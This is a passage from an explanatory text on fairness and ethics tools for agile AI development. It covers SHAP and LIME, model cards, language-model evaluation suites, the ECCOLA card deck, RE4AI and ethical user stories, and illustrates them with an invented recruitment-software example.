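SHAP and LIME explain a single output, such as one applicant's score. Both can work with any model because they only need to give it inputs and record the outputs.

SHAP adapts a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for dividing the result of a joint effort among the players who took part. Here the players are features, the pieces of information that the model uses. Let v(S) be the model's average score when only the features in the set S are known and the others take values from background data. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, give the contribution of feature i as

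φᵢ = Σ [s! (d − s − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where d is the number of features, s is the number in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. This is the average change in the score when feature i joins the others, taken over every order in which they could join.

Suppose a model scores applicants on two features, experience and a career gap, and its average score is 50. For one applicant, the expected score is 60 when only experience is known, 40 when only the career gap is known, and 46 when both are known. Experience adds 10 points if it comes first (50 to 60) and 6 if it comes second (40 to 46), so its SHAP value is the average, 8. The gap subtracts 10 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, so its value is −12. The two values add up to −4, the difference between the average score and this applicant's score.

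With d features, an exact calculation covers 2^d sets of features, more than a billion when d is 30, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts for particular types of model. Someone also has to decide whether the background values come from a fixed reference applicant, applicants in general, or applicants who resemble this one, and each choice can produce different contributions.

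LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. Kaye and Dixon note that because the alterations are random, a second run on the same applicant can produce a different explanation.

During a sprint, developers can use either method for debugging. If postcode contributes heavily to many scores, they can investigate, or write a test that fails when postcode is among the top five factors. A team can also build explanations into the product, for example by showing recruiters the main reasons for a score, but there is less evidence that this helps.

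Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, several of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested eight versions of SHAP with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The participants made 3,735 reviews of cases from five data sets on fraud, credit and similar risks. They saw the model's score either with one of the eight explanations or with none, in random order, and the rest of the screen stayed the same. None of the versions made their decisions more accurate than the score without an explanation, but explanations made them more confident. Standard technical measures of explanation quality did not predict which explanations people found clear. The study did not cover hiring, but a recruiter reading a score beside a list of factors is in much the same position. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which Jesus and colleagues found that people given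 LIME or SHAP explanations were less accurate than people given only the raw data.

A mathematical result gives further reason for caution. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could be, beyond what the score alone reveals. They take all the models that would give an applicant the same score, keep those that would also give the same explanation, and check whether the remaining set is less complex. SHAP passes this test for shallow decision trees but fails it for trees of unlimited depth, because trees that agree on one applicant's score and SHAP values can still treat other people in almost any way. The proof applies to someone who has one explanation and knows nothing else about the model, such as a rejected applicant. It is less of a problem for a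 developer who can run thousands of cases and inspect the model directly.

An explanation might still help rejected applicants. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts expect from explanations under EU data protection law, participants called SHAP plots "somewhat useful", "uninformative" or too difficult. One thought that customers could contest a decision even without understanding the explanation, because they would know where to inquire further. For that to work, the company has to provide someone to hear the objection. A value of −12 for a career gap also doesn't show whether the gap should count against an applicant.

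### Model cards and datasheets

A datasheet explains why and how somebody collected a data set, whom it covers, who is missing and what it should not be used for. A model card gives a trained model's intended use, uses to avoid, known limitations, and test results broken down by group. The recruitment team's card could report all the rates calculated above, add that the test covered 200 past applications, and warn employers against using the ranking to reject people automatically. Developers can generate the test results with a fairness toolkit, but people have to write most of the rest.

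The natural time to revise a model card is when the team retrains the model during a sprint, and the team can require the revision before it counts the work as finished. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025), one practitioner describes a team that designed model cards with results by gender, age and region and recorded everything in Jira, a program for managing a backlog. The team also used sprint planning templates to make sure that it discussed fairness during backlog revisions and retrospectives.

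Deng and colleagues found that companies use such documents more than they did before 2022, and that some now include good documentation in staff performance targets. Fast iteration is an obstacle because a card goes out of date whenever the model changes. Practitioners also reported that standards differ between teams, that it is unclear who owns the documents, and that they fear filling them in becomes a compliance exercise.

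Of the four kinds of tool, the model card comes closest to addressing project-level decisions, because it has fields for intended and excluded uses. Someone filling in those fields may ask whether small employers should have access to the ranking. But the team can enter any answer, and it has usually built most of the feature by the time there is a model to document. Several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed call for documents that also record early choices, such as how the team formulated the problem.

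### Evaluation suites for language models

The fairness metrics above assume that a model makes one decision about each person. A language model produces text, and a single request may have thousands of acceptable answers. Developers therefore test it with an evaluation suite, a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. A program sends each prompt to the model, often several times because the answers vary. It then compares the answers with a reference, runs a classifier on them (to detect abusive language, for example), or has a second language model grade them against written criteria. Finally, it reports a pass rate for each topic. A team can run the suite whenever it switches to a new model or edits the model's instructions, and stop the release if a pass rate falls.

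If the recruitment team replaced its ranking model with a general-purpose language model that reads CVs, the team could write 300 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. The suite would report how often the scores within a pair differ and whether one group of names does worse on average. This tests only the effect of names, so a model could pass and still select 50% of group A and 38% of group B, for example by marking down career gaps that are more common in group B.

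A practitioner interviewed by Boufaied and colleagues described a simple test of this kind. A team gave a chatbot the same query twice, once for Christians and once for Muslims, and considered it fair if the results were equal. The team rephrased its queries many times and picked the versions on which the chatbot reacted least to sensitive attributes. That may be a sensible way to word a product's instructions, but it would hide bias if the team then tested the chatbot with the same queries.

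A ready-made evaluation suite covers only what its makers thought to include. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners struggle to define a fair output for generative systems or to identify which groups a system affects, and that standard fairness libraries lack support for judging a whole conversation. Kaye and Dixon discuss a Singapore government catalogue of evaluation methods that describes the available techniques as tending to be Western-centric. A high score may therefore be weak evidence that a system treats applicants in Jakarta or Nairobi fairly.

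### How practitioners use the tools

In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, most participants before 2022 had little familiarity with fairness toolkits. Studies since 2023 describe people who use the toolkits to audit products and who adapt SHAP and LIME to their own purposes. Interviews by Boufaied and colleagues suggest that such use is far from universal. Of 26 practitioners with experience across 23 countries, three used explicit fairness metrics, while 11 relied on ordinary performance measures such as accuracy. The two findings are compatible because the samples differ. The review draws mainly on participants in the United States and Europe and includes some recent studies of fairness specialists, whereas Boufaied and colleagues interviewed mostly AI engineers, researchers and data scientists.

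Accuracy is a poor substitute for a fairness metric. One interviewee said that a model is fair if its accuracy is above 80%. The recruitment model has an accuracy of exactly 80% in each group, but its selection rates and precision differ considerably between groups.

People who do use the specialised tools also make mistakes with them. The review by Deng and colleagues describes several.

- Balayn and colleagues (2023) found practitioners who ran every metric in a toolkit without understanding them and then used the ones they had picked to argue that the model was fair. When metrics conflict, as they do in the recruitment example, this method will often produce at least one pass.
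- In a study from 2022, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the applicant's sex or a similar attribute from the data. A model can often reconstruct such an attribute from others, such as career gaps, and a team that no longer holds it cannot measure the difference between groups.
- Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed data scientists who trusted explanation charts they did not fully understand, and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour by the model. Studies from 2023 to 2025 found the same pattern.

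Better training and better software would both help with these mistakes. *Bita* (2025), which proposes a conversational assistant for fairness testing, reports that adoption of existing testing tools is still limited and that their faults include broken dependencies, thin documentation and an assumption of expert knowledge. Neither remedy would change who takes part in the decisions. According to *I think this is fair* (2025), current toolkits leave out stakeholders without AI expertise, and most research that asks such people about fairness avoids showing them how the metrics work. In the recruitment company, a developer would probably pick the metric, and applicants would not know that anyone had made a choice.

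Most of this evidence is what practitioners told researchers. Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews, three observed people at work through contextual inquiry, and two ran controlled experiments. The evidence is good for showing that misunderstandings occur, but not for showing how often they make the product worse.

### Governance tools that recommend contested techniques

Governments and international bodies also publish guidance that points teams to these techniques. Kaye and Dixon examined 18 governance tools in detail and found that seven mention, recommend or include SHAP, LIME or a fairness measure derived from the four-fifths rule. They call these uses "off-label", like prescribing a drug for a condition it was not approved to treat.

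The count combines different kinds of cases. Singapore's AI Verify is testing software that uses SHAP, while Chile's standard terms for buying AI systems merely mention that LIME could serve as an explanation tool. A US government framework counts because it names AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance, and AI Fairness 360 counts because the documentation for one of its algorithms cites research that uses the 80% benchmark. Only one of the 18, from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, appears to name the four-fifths rule directly. That rule is a rule of thumb from US employment law and has no legal standing in Singapore. A related document from the same authority warns that explanation techniques may themselves introduce bias.

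The 2023 figure of seven in 18 shows how a technique can gain official backing without the conditions originally attached to its use, but it doesn't show that seven governments gave bad advice. A developer who finds a limit of 0.8 in a recommended library may not know that it came from American hiring guidelines.

### The case for measuring anyway

Defenders of these tools reply that a team is more likely to fix a problem once somebody has measured it. Kaye and Dixon themselves call the impulse to measure AI's effects positive. The COMPAS dispute also supports the argument. Few people outside the courts would have debated the software's error rates if ProPublica had not calculated them, and Chouldechova used the data it published to work out where the difference came from. An earlier version of her paper, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), adds that the alternative is human judgement,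 which a large literature finds to be less accurate on average than data-driven risk assessment. Human judgement may also have racial biases of its own, according to the paper. On this view, people should work to remove the instruments' quantifiable biases.

The reply is especially strong in agile development, where work that is not in the backlog rarely gets done. A practitioner told Boufaied and colleagues that fairness would lose priority "unless fairness was explicitly framed as a product requirement", and another called it "a cherry on top of the cake". A failing test is harder to put off than a general concern because it gives the developers a number and a date, and the product owner has to schedule the repair or decide openly to release without it.

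There is little direct evidence that teams that measure fairness build fairer systems than teams that don't. A team can also meet a target without making its system fairer. The recruitment team could raise its ratio from 0.76 to 0.8 by selecting two more people from group B, whether or not they were qualified, and the release would go ahead. The argument for measuring is still persuasive for harms that somebody has defined and can count. It doesn't extend to project-level decisions, because no test fails when a team overlooks them.

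## Card decks that put ethical questions into each sprint

Ethics card decks are designed to help a team notice ethical questions it has not yet considered, whereas an automated test can check only what somebody has already decided to measure. Each card presents one issue with questions for discussion, and the team picks the cards that fit its current work. Agile developers already know the format from Planning Poker, a card game for estimating how much work a task will take.

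The history of one such deck, ECCOLA, is unusually well documented, including its failures. Vakkuri and colleagues began work on it at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland in 2018 and had reached the seventh version by 2021.

### How ECCOLA works

The deck has 21 cards in eight themes. Most of the content comes from two sets of guidelines, one from the engineering association IEEE and one from an EU expert group.

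| Theme | Cards | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Analyze | 1 | who the stakeholders are and how the system affects them |
| Transparency | 6 | how the system works, how the team built it, what people learn about it |
| Safety and security | 3 | accidents and attacks |
| Fairness | 2 | who can use the system and who has a say in it |
| Data | 2 | privacy and the quality of data |
| Agency and oversight | 2 | people's control over the system |
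| Wellbeing | 2 | effects on society and the environment |
| Accountability | 3 | audits, redress and responsibility for harm |

The counts come from the 2021 paper. Its table lists card 7 under safety and security, but the card 7 shown in the paper is about privacy and data, so the counts for those two themes may be swapped.

Each card has three parts: why the issue matters, what to do about it, and a practical example. The right half is blank so developers can write on it. The part on what to do consists of questions, and the deck contains no answers, because Vakkuri and colleagues think ethics has few correct ones. In an earlier paper on the deck, they set a different aim for each kind of user. A product owner should produce non-functional requirements written as user stories. A team should talk the issues through, and a developer working alone should at least become aware of them.

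Before development starts, everyone who will use the deck reads all the cards. The team then sorts them into piles for the planning stage, for the rest of development and, if necessary, for the end of the project. After that, it repeats three steps in every sprint:

1. Prepare: the team chooses the relevant cards and writes down why it chose some and left out others.
2. Review: developers keep the chosen cards at hand while they work and note on them what they did and discussed.
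3. Evaluate: the team checks that it carried out the planned actions, revises its selection and holds a retrospective.

### One sprint of the recruitment project

Suppose the recruitment team uses ECCOLA during the sprint when it adds the ranking to recruiters' screens. The product owner and developers choose five cards. The choices and notes below are invented.

| Card | Why the team chose it | Note on the card after the sprint |
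|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder analysis | Applicants never use the software | Applicants are now on our list. We have not spoken to any. |
| Communication | Nobody tells applicants about the ranking | New user story: a notice on the application form. |
| Privacy and data | CVs contain home addresses | The model no longer receives the postcode. |
| Data quality | The model learned from recruiters' past invitations | Old prejudices may be in there. Compare groups before release. |
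| Human oversight | One employer wants automatic rejection | Rejection stays manual for now. Product owner will ask management for a rule. |

The team sets aside the other 16 cards and gives a short reason for each, such as "matter for the legal department" for the three accountability cards.

At the end of the sprint, the team has five cards with notes, 16 reasons for leaving cards out, a new backlog item and a question for management. If an employer later switches on automatic rejection, somebody can look up who postponed the decision and when. The notes on applicants, the notice and automatic rejection all concern project-level decisions.

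Those notes don't guarantee action, though. The product owner can leave the notice at the bottom of the backlog for months, and management may never reply. By the time the team took up the cards, management had also promised customers the feature, so it was too late for an open discussion of whether to rank applicants at all.

### A first attempt with a procedure from business ethics

The deck grew out of an experiment that went badly. In early 2018 the Jyväskylä researchers searched for an AI ethics method that developers could use, found none, and borrowed RESOLVEDD from business ethics. RESOLVEDD is a nine-step procedure for reaching and justifying an ethical decision. Pfeiffer and Forsberg introduced it in 1993 to teach practical ethics to undergraduates. It requires no knowledge of philosophy, which made it attractive for software developers.

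Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, studied five teams of four or five students whose course required them to use RESOLVEDD, a nine-step procedure. The teams had ten weeks to develop a concept and a prototype for a futuristic product, and the researchers interviewed each team afterwards. One team called the procedure a "burden" that it remembered only when it had already designed something. That team found ordinary conversations about ethics much more useful, and then fitted the results into the nine steps to satisfy the requirement. Another team complained that RESOLVEDD gave no answers.

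The students' discussions still led one team, which worried about misuse of its vehicle, to add biometric registration so that only the owner could use it. Working through the steps also left a written record of decisions and reasons, but it did not help with accountability. Some teams left responsibility for harm to the end user, and others could not explain who would bear it.

Vakkuri and Kemell concluded, on thin evidence, that commitment to such a method disappears once its use is no longer required, and that the mere presence of an ethical tool makes developers more responsible. None of the teams came to value RESOLVEDD for its own sake, but the researchers did not follow any of them into a later project to see whether they dropped it. All five teams had to use the procedure, so it is impossible to tell whether its nine steps made a difference or whether an instruction to think about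 ethics would have been enough. Vakkuri and Kemell leave open whether any other method would have worked equally well.

Many companies moved to agile development because management decided on it, whatever the developers thought. Vakkuri and Kemell suggest that companies might adopt an ethics method the same way, for instance through the product manager.

### How the deck became modular

The researchers kept the written record from RESOLVEDD and began designing a method specific to AI. They described the first version of ECCOLA in Essence, a notation for software development methods that uses cards, so ECCOLA became a deck. They also took some inspiration from value sensitive design, an older approach to building human values into technology that has its own card deck. In early 2019 they tried three versions in quick succession in one course, where 27 student teams were developing ideas for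 autonomous shipping.

| Version | Who tried it | What the researchers learned | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 student teams | The language was too academic and the Essence symbols were confusing | Added practical examples, removed academic references |
| 2 | The same teams | Students could not see how the cards fitted together | Added an instruction sheet and card numbers |
| 3 | The same teams | The process was too heavy, and teams made less use of the cards on principles | Dropped the Essence notation and made the deck modular |
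| 4, adapted for blockchain | Two members of a software project | They used about six cards per cycle | Added themes, space for notes and more on stakeholders |
| 5 | Eight researchers at a workshop | Some examples made sense only to people who knew the incident | Expanded the examples, colour-coded the themes |
| 6 | Workshops and the first company users | Some wording was open to misunderstanding | Simplified the text and numbered the items on each card |

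Although the students had read a book about Essence before the course, they still found the notation confusing and in effect had to learn two methods at once.

To see which cards the teams used, the researchers collected the decks and scored the notes on each card: 0 for no notes, 1 for single words, and 2 for sentences or more. Fifty-three percent of the teams used the cards that described AI ethics principles, compared with an average of 75% for the other cards. Students most used the cards about practical matters, such as data handling, and about the project as a whole. They least used the cards about accountability and other issues specific to AI ethics.

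The early versions came with a fixed process that each team was supposed to repeat in full. The students instead used individual cards where they saw fit, and Version 4 made this the official method. The blockchain project, which used Scrum, then gave the change some support, since its two participants reported that the cards worked well alongside their existing process.

### Leaving out the uncomfortable cards

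A team that chooses its own cards can leave out those it would rather not discuss. Vakkuri and colleagues raise this problem themselves, and they do not know whether users make informed decisions about which cards to exclude, or whether going through the whole deck in every sprint would lead to more thought about ethics.

The figures from the course do not prove that teams avoid awkward subjects. The researchers' impression was that students found the principles difficult or irrelevant, and the cards were hard to read at that stage. Notes are also an imperfect measure, because a team can discuss a card at length and write nothing on it. Still, students used the accountability cards least even though the instructions then told them to use every card, and the modular deck allows teams to leave cards out.

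The temptation to set cards aside is probably stronger in a company than in a course. Developers know how to do the work that a card on data quality leads to, but a card on redress may lead to an argument with the managers who promised the feature. The recruitment team had a plausible reason for setting the accountability cards aside, and it will have the same reason in later sprints.

The written reasons for leaving cards out offer some protection, as long as someone outside the team reads them. A team could also adopt its own rule, such as leaving no card out for more than three sprints in a row. If the whole deck became compulsory again, developers who had to comment on 21 cards every two weeks might well do what the RESOLVEDD students did, which was to fill in the required steps after the real discussion was over.

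### What the company cases can support

Three companies adopted ECCOLA in 2020. Eleven people in all were using it when the 2021 paper appeared.

| Company | Business | People using ECCOLA |
|---|---|---|
| A, fewer than 30 employees | software for maritime logistics | a project owner and two developers |
| B, fewer than 10 employees | data-driven software | a project owner, two developers and two consultants |
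| C, more than 250 employees | multinational software consulting | a project owner and two developers |

All three companies considered themselves agile, and none reported difficulty combining the deck with its existing way of working, although the first versions had drawn complaints. But the projects were still running, and the researchers had notes from regular meetings rather than formal interviews or annotated cards, so they could not yet tell what any company had decided differently because of ECCOLA. Each company had also received an introductory workshop and continuing attention from the deck's designers, which a team that only downloads the cards would not get.

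Vakkuri and colleagues contradict themselves on whether ECCOLA makes teams consider ethics more than they otherwise would. In one paragraph, they write that they cannot argue this from their data because they used no control groups, but in the next they write that the claim can already be made. The cautious statement is sounder, because the bolder one rests partly on the RESOLVEDD study, which also had no comparison group, and partly on research that found companies largely ignoring ethics. A separate experiment has compared user stories written by teams that used the cards with those written by teams that did not.

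Vakkuri and colleagues claim only that the ECCOLA deck raises ethical awareness and leaves a record of how a team made its decisions. They do not claim that it produces ethical systems, because they know of no measure of how ethical an AI system is, and the developers and their company decide what to do about any problem the cards reveal. The students' annotated cards directly support the claim about records. The evidence for awareness is weaker because the researchers did not ask anyone about their attitudes beforehand. As a more demanding test, they suggest checking whether the deck helps organisations meet a particular set of guidelines, such as the EU's.

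Later work has added cases but no comparisons. *Implementation of Ethically Aligned Design with Ethical User stories* (2021) covers a project to digitalise a passenger terminal, in which participants used the cards to write user stories about passenger flow. *Governance of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Systems* (2021), which looks for gaps in how ECCOLA deals with governance, notes that the method had not been analysed beyond its own development and validation. *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems* (2025) describes ECCOLA as validated through case studies. Such studies can show that a team can use the deck, but not how the project would have gone without it.

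### Tokens and scores for the whole product

Because ECCOLA works sprint by sprint, a team can use it for a year without an overall picture of which issues it has dealt with. Antikainen, Agbese and colleagues (2021) propose a way to get that picture in *A Deployment Model to Extend Ethically Aligned AI Implementation Method ECCOLA*. At the start, everyone with an interest in the product receives 21 tokens and distributes them among the cards according to how much they expect each issue to matter once the product is in use. The totals give an order of priority. Later, each participant rates from 1 to 5 how well the project has covered each card. A chart shows average ratings of 4 or more in green, from 3 to 4 in yellow and below 3 in red.

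Suppose five people do this for the recruitment software. These are their invented figures for the card on redress.

| | Product owner | Developer | Recruiter | Lawyer | Applicants' representative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 15 in total |
| Coverage score | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.4 on average (yellow) |

Five people have 105 tokens for 21 cards, an average of five per card. Redress receives 15, which makes it a high priority even though four of the five participants hardly cared about it. The token system can therefore give weight to a minority with a strong interest. The coverage score gives the minority's view little weight, because the average is yellow even though the only person speaking for applicants thinks the project has failed them. The chart also shows disagreement about priorities by counting the people whose tokens differ from the median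 by more than one. Here the count is one, and it would still be one if the applicants' representative had given four tokens instead of nine.

The proposal addresses skipped cards. Everyone scores the whole deck, so an issue the team has set aside in every sprint should show up in red. At the end, the participants meet to discuss the chart and either judge the product "sufficiently ethical" or send it back for more work. But the model is conceptual. Antikainen and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary product, draw heavily on the lead author's 24 years of professional experience, and leave tests in real projects to later studies.

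The extension also differs on who should use the cards. In the 2021 paper, Vakkuri and colleagues call ECCOLA a tool for developers and product owners, and say that a company cannot implement ethics by hiring an expert. Antikainen and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, argue that many ethical questions require knowledge that developers lack, such as of compliance or risk management, and want everyone with a stake in the product to take part from the beginning. The wider group makes more sense for project-level decisions, since developers can raise the question of liability but cannot answer it, although such a group is much harder to assemble every two weeks.

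Another proposed extension would add a 22nd card, on how long to keep information and when to dispose of it.

### The RE4AI Ethical Guide

Notes on a card are easy to forget once the sprint is over. In *Guide for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Requirements Elicitation*, Cerqueira, Azevedo and colleagues (2022) tried to connect such notes more closely to the backlog. They adapted ECCOLA's text for a website, the RE4AI Ethical Guide, where users can filter cards and compare them side by side. The cards follow eleven principles, including solidarity and dignity, that Ryan and Stahl had compiled from 91 guidelines.

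In the planning meeting, the participants choose cards for the sprint and read them aloud. The developers then answer the cards' questions as user stories and write down their reasoning. Customers and other stakeholders check the stories and may request changes. One card uses recruitment as its example and recommends that a company state clearly what data it collects about candidates and why. The recruitment team might write this as: "As an applicant, I want to know that software ranks my CV, so that I can ask for a person to read it." The user in this story is an applicant, whereas the original feature request included only recruiters.

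Sources differ on the size of the deck. Cerqueira and colleagues count 26 cards: 24 on the principles, one on stakeholders and one for an overall evaluation. *Exploring Ethical Requirements Elicitation for Applications in the Context of AI*, a later focus group evaluation by Cerqueira and Canedo, also gives 26. The RE4AI Ethical Guide's *Ethics in AI* page gives 25, probably because the numbering starts at 0 and the 26th card is therefore numbered 25.

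Many of Cerqueira and colleagues' cards recommend free software, which ECCOLA's do not. They began with 21 tools and kept 11 that developers could apply in practice. Seven of these serve justice and fairness, and six serve transparency. One tool covers both and is also the only one for non-maleficence, responsibility and sustainability. They had no tool to suggest for the remaining six principles, including privacy and autonomy, so the cards for those principles offer only questions.

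To evaluate the guide, the researchers invited students on computing courses at a university in Brasília to try it and fill in a questionnaire.

| Statement | Students who agreed or strongly agreed (of 40) |
|---|---|
| The questions are easy to understand | 31 |
| Answering them can help to produce requirements | 30 |
| I would use the guide for this purpose | 30 |
| The suggested tools are useful | 30 |
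| The guide improved my ethical awareness | 27 |

The approval is less impressive than it looks because the researchers discarded 49 of the 89 responses as incomplete, and students who disliked the guide may have been more likely to give up. Some who finished found the guide too long. They asked for a checklist for daily work, a shorter version for projects with one or two developers, and an order of priority for teams that cannot cover every principle. The researchers also collected opinions about the guide but did not assess the quality of any user stories.

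### Shorter games and automated advocates

Other decks take less of a team's time or add more structure to the discussion. *The Moral-IT Deck* (2020) combines question cards with a printed board that groups use to work through an impact assessment. Its designers tested it in five workshops with 20 participants from research and business. The board may help a group reach a conclusion, but a workshop is a single event, so the team has to find its own way to return to the questions in later sprints.

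*Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems* describes the manual work as a bottleneck for teams that want to move quickly, and criticises ECCOLA and RE4AI for depending on the continuing involvement of many stakeholders. It explores using language models to generate ethical requirements instead. A model could fill in ECCOLA's 21 cards faster than a team could read them, and it might be particularly useful for arguing for the cards a team has left out. But the RESOLVEDD students valued their conversations more than the documents they produced, and a model arguing on behalf of applicants would do so without input from any of them.

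*D4A Flash Cards on Data Ethics* (2025), from VIVES Hogeschool in Belgium, contains discussion exercises short enough to fit into a planning meeting. In one 10-to-12-minute exercise, each member of a mixed group writes down two or three essential values, the group sorts them into clusters, and everyone votes for the two most at risk in the project. Another exercise is a game about scenarios in which the project causes harm. Its example is an energy-use project whose data could have stigmatised poor neighbourhoods. In response, the team set a minimum level of aggregation for the data and designed its dashboards with social services.

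The harm game also has criteria for judging whether it worked. Participants should have analysed at least two vulnerable groups, their remedies should be changes in behaviour or in the system rather than intentions, and the new design choices should appear in the project file. By these criteria, the recruitment team's sprint with ECCOLA achieved little, because only one of the five notes on its cards, the removal of the postcode, records a change to the system.

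## Ethical user stories

In 2021, the University of Jyväskylä researchers who developed ECCOLA began writing the ethical concerns from its cards as user stories so that they could go into the backlog. They define an ethical user story as a user story prompted by an ethical concern and linked to a named part of an ethical framework.

### From a concern to a finished feature

Halme, Jantunen and colleagues (2024), in *Making Ethics Practical*, describe four steps.

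1. Motivation: the people with a stake in the project agree that they want to deal with ethical issues and decide what they hope to achieve. The pressure may come from a customer.
2. Ethical framework: the team chooses something that defines which issues count as ethical. It can be a card deck, a set of guidelines or even a moral theory, but it should suit the kind of system the team is building.
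3. Story: the participants discuss the issues, take notes, and turn the notes into user stories with acceptance criteria.
4. Product: the team derives functional and non-functional requirements from the stories, breaks them into tasks and builds them.

The template's one unusual field, the ethical reference, records which part of the framework a story comes from, such as the number of an ECCOLA card. Anyone can then search the backlog for every story about privacy and see which ones the team has finished. Without the field, somebody would have to work this out later from old project documents.

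Whether a user story counts as ethical depends on why somebody wrote it. A story about back-ups can look purely technical and still qualify if the writer wanted to protect people from losing their records. If another team wrote the same story for commercial reasons, it would be an ordinary user story.

### A passenger's data in a smart harbour

The best-documented examples come from SMARTER, a Finnish research and development project with ten industrial partners and five research institutes. The partners were planning AI systems for port terminals, including software to manage passenger flow. In an online workshop in summer 2021, a participant wrote "Could there be privacy problems" in response to ECCOLA's card on privacy and data. Researchers later turned the note into a user story, which Halme and colleagues present in a completed template.

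| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | Concerned passenger |
| As a | passenger |
| I want to | be certain that the system keeps no more of my data than it needs |
| So that | nobody can steal or misuse the data |
| Acceptance criteria | Data collection and storage comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The operator has a privacy policy in force and tells people about it. The system anonymises or destroys identifying data within the legal time limit. |
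| Ethical reference | ECCOLA card 7 |

Developers can act on the story. For example, they can turn the time limit into an automatic deletion job and write a test for it. But the acceptance criteria mostly repeat what EU law requires, and they do not specify which data are unnecessary.

In another workshop note, a participant asked whether passengers who refuse permission should lose access to the service. Halme, Agbese and colleagues (2021) print the resulting user story in *Implementation of Ethically Aligned Design with Ethical User stories in SMART terminal*. In it, a booking site manager wants passengers to agree to the terms before they book, so that nobody breaks the law when they enter the terminal. Under the acceptance criterion, passengers cannot finish buying a ticket until they accept the terms and the collection of a required minimum of data. The story therefore makes consent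 compulsory, which settles the project-level decision the participant had asked about.

In one story from the same collection, a security officer gets a call from the police and wants an AI system to help find a particular face in the terminal. The researchers filed it under ECCOLA's card on traceability. *Ethical User stories*, a 2022 paper by Halme, Agbese and colleagues on the same project, describes that card as concerning why the AI acts as it does, whereas the story is about tracing people. An ethical reference therefore shows which card a story came from, but somebody still has to judge whether the story addresses that card's concern.

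### An applicant's story

The recruitment team could use this invented user story to add one employer's request for automatic rejection to the backlog while it waits for management to decide on it.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | A person decides |
| As an | applicant |
| I want | a recruiter to read my CV before the employer rejects me |
| So that | a low score alone cannot end my application |
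| Acceptance criteria | The software cannot change an application's status to "rejected". A recruiter can do so only after opening the CV. The system records who rejected the application and when. |
| Ethical reference | ECCOLA, human oversight |

Developers can test all three criteria automatically. But a recruiter could satisfy them by opening each CV for two seconds, so the team might want to check later how long recruiters spend on low-ranked applications. The story doesn't resolve the disagreement with the employer, but the product owner now has to schedule, postpone or delete the story, and the rest of the team can see the decision.

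The story presupposes the ranking. A developer who thinks the company should not rank applicants at all could write "As an applicant, I want no software to rank me", but the team could not build that and show it at the sprint review, because it is an argument for deleting another story. User stories work well for setting conditions on a system, but they are a poor way to decide whether to build it.

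Agile teams often check the quality of their stories with INVEST, six criteria that William Wake introduced in 2003. The applicant's story meets most of them.

| Criterion | Meaning | The applicant's story |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | does not depend on or overlap with other stories | yes, given the planned ranking |
| Negotiable | leaves the details open to discussion | yes, recruiters could confirm a rejection in several ways |
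| Valuable | benefits purchasers or users | doubtful, as applicants are neither |
| Estimable | developers can estimate the work | yes |
| Small | covers little enough for an accurate estimate | yes, a few days' work |
| Testable | a test can show whether the team has fulfilled it | yes |

The third INVEST criterion, "valuable", is a poor fit for ethical user stories because it means valuable to customers or users. AI systems also affect many people who neither buy nor use them, and a team that applies the criterion literally would give lower ratings to stories written on those people's behalf.

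### Fifteen student teams with two kinds of cards

In 2021 the Jyväskylä researchers published an experiment on whether ECCOLA changes the user stories teams write. Fifteen teams of three to five master's students spent six weeks developing software for a real company. Nine teams received four ECCOLA cards, on stakeholder analysis, system reliability, privacy and data, and system security. The other six received neutral cards, which explained stakeholder analysis and functional and non-functional requirements without discussing ethics.

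The teams wrote 298 stories, about 20 per team in both groups. The researchers classified the stories by whether human or technical aspects dominated and coded them by subject. Two teachers and a researcher marked each story as meeting or failing each INVEST criterion.

| Measure | ECCOLA cards (9 teams, 179 stories) | Neutral cards (6 teams, 119 stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred stories | 61% | 31% |
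| Technology-centred stories | 38% | 65% |
| Stories about usability | 29% | 9% |
| Stories about people's agency | 8% | 2% |
| Stories about security | 15% | 15% |
| Average INVEST score | 60.7% | 53.2% |
| Score for "independent" | 69.9% | 46.5% |

The share of human-centred stories was twice as high in the teams with ECCOLA cards as in the other teams. One of the cards was about security, but the teams that had it wrote no more about security than the others did. The researchers concluded that the cards had not affected how much the stories dealt with the cards' themes. They suggested that students may already have known enough about subjects like security and privacy, and that the cards may need changing.

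The average story met about 3.6 of the six quality criteria in the ECCOLA group and 3.2 in the other group, a modest difference. The ECCOLA teams scored higher on every criterion except "valuable". If the criteria count equally, independence alone accounts for about half of the gap.

The cards may not have caused all of these differences. Students in the ECCOLA group had more experience of agile development and Scrum, which probably helped them write good user stories. According to Halme and colleagues, the ECCOLA group also attended a lecture on ethical frameworks, while the other group's lecture covered only how to write stories. The researchers formed teams by ranking students on their confidence in programming, gave odd- and even-numbered teams different decks, and merged some teams when students dropped out, so the decks were not randomly assigned.

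The researchers also reported no test of statistical significance. The 298 stories come from only 15 teams, and a team that likes technical stories may write 20 of them, so the stories may not be independent. If they were, chance would almost never produce a gap of 30 percentage points. A proper test would compare the teams' averages, and other researchers could run one because the stories are available online.

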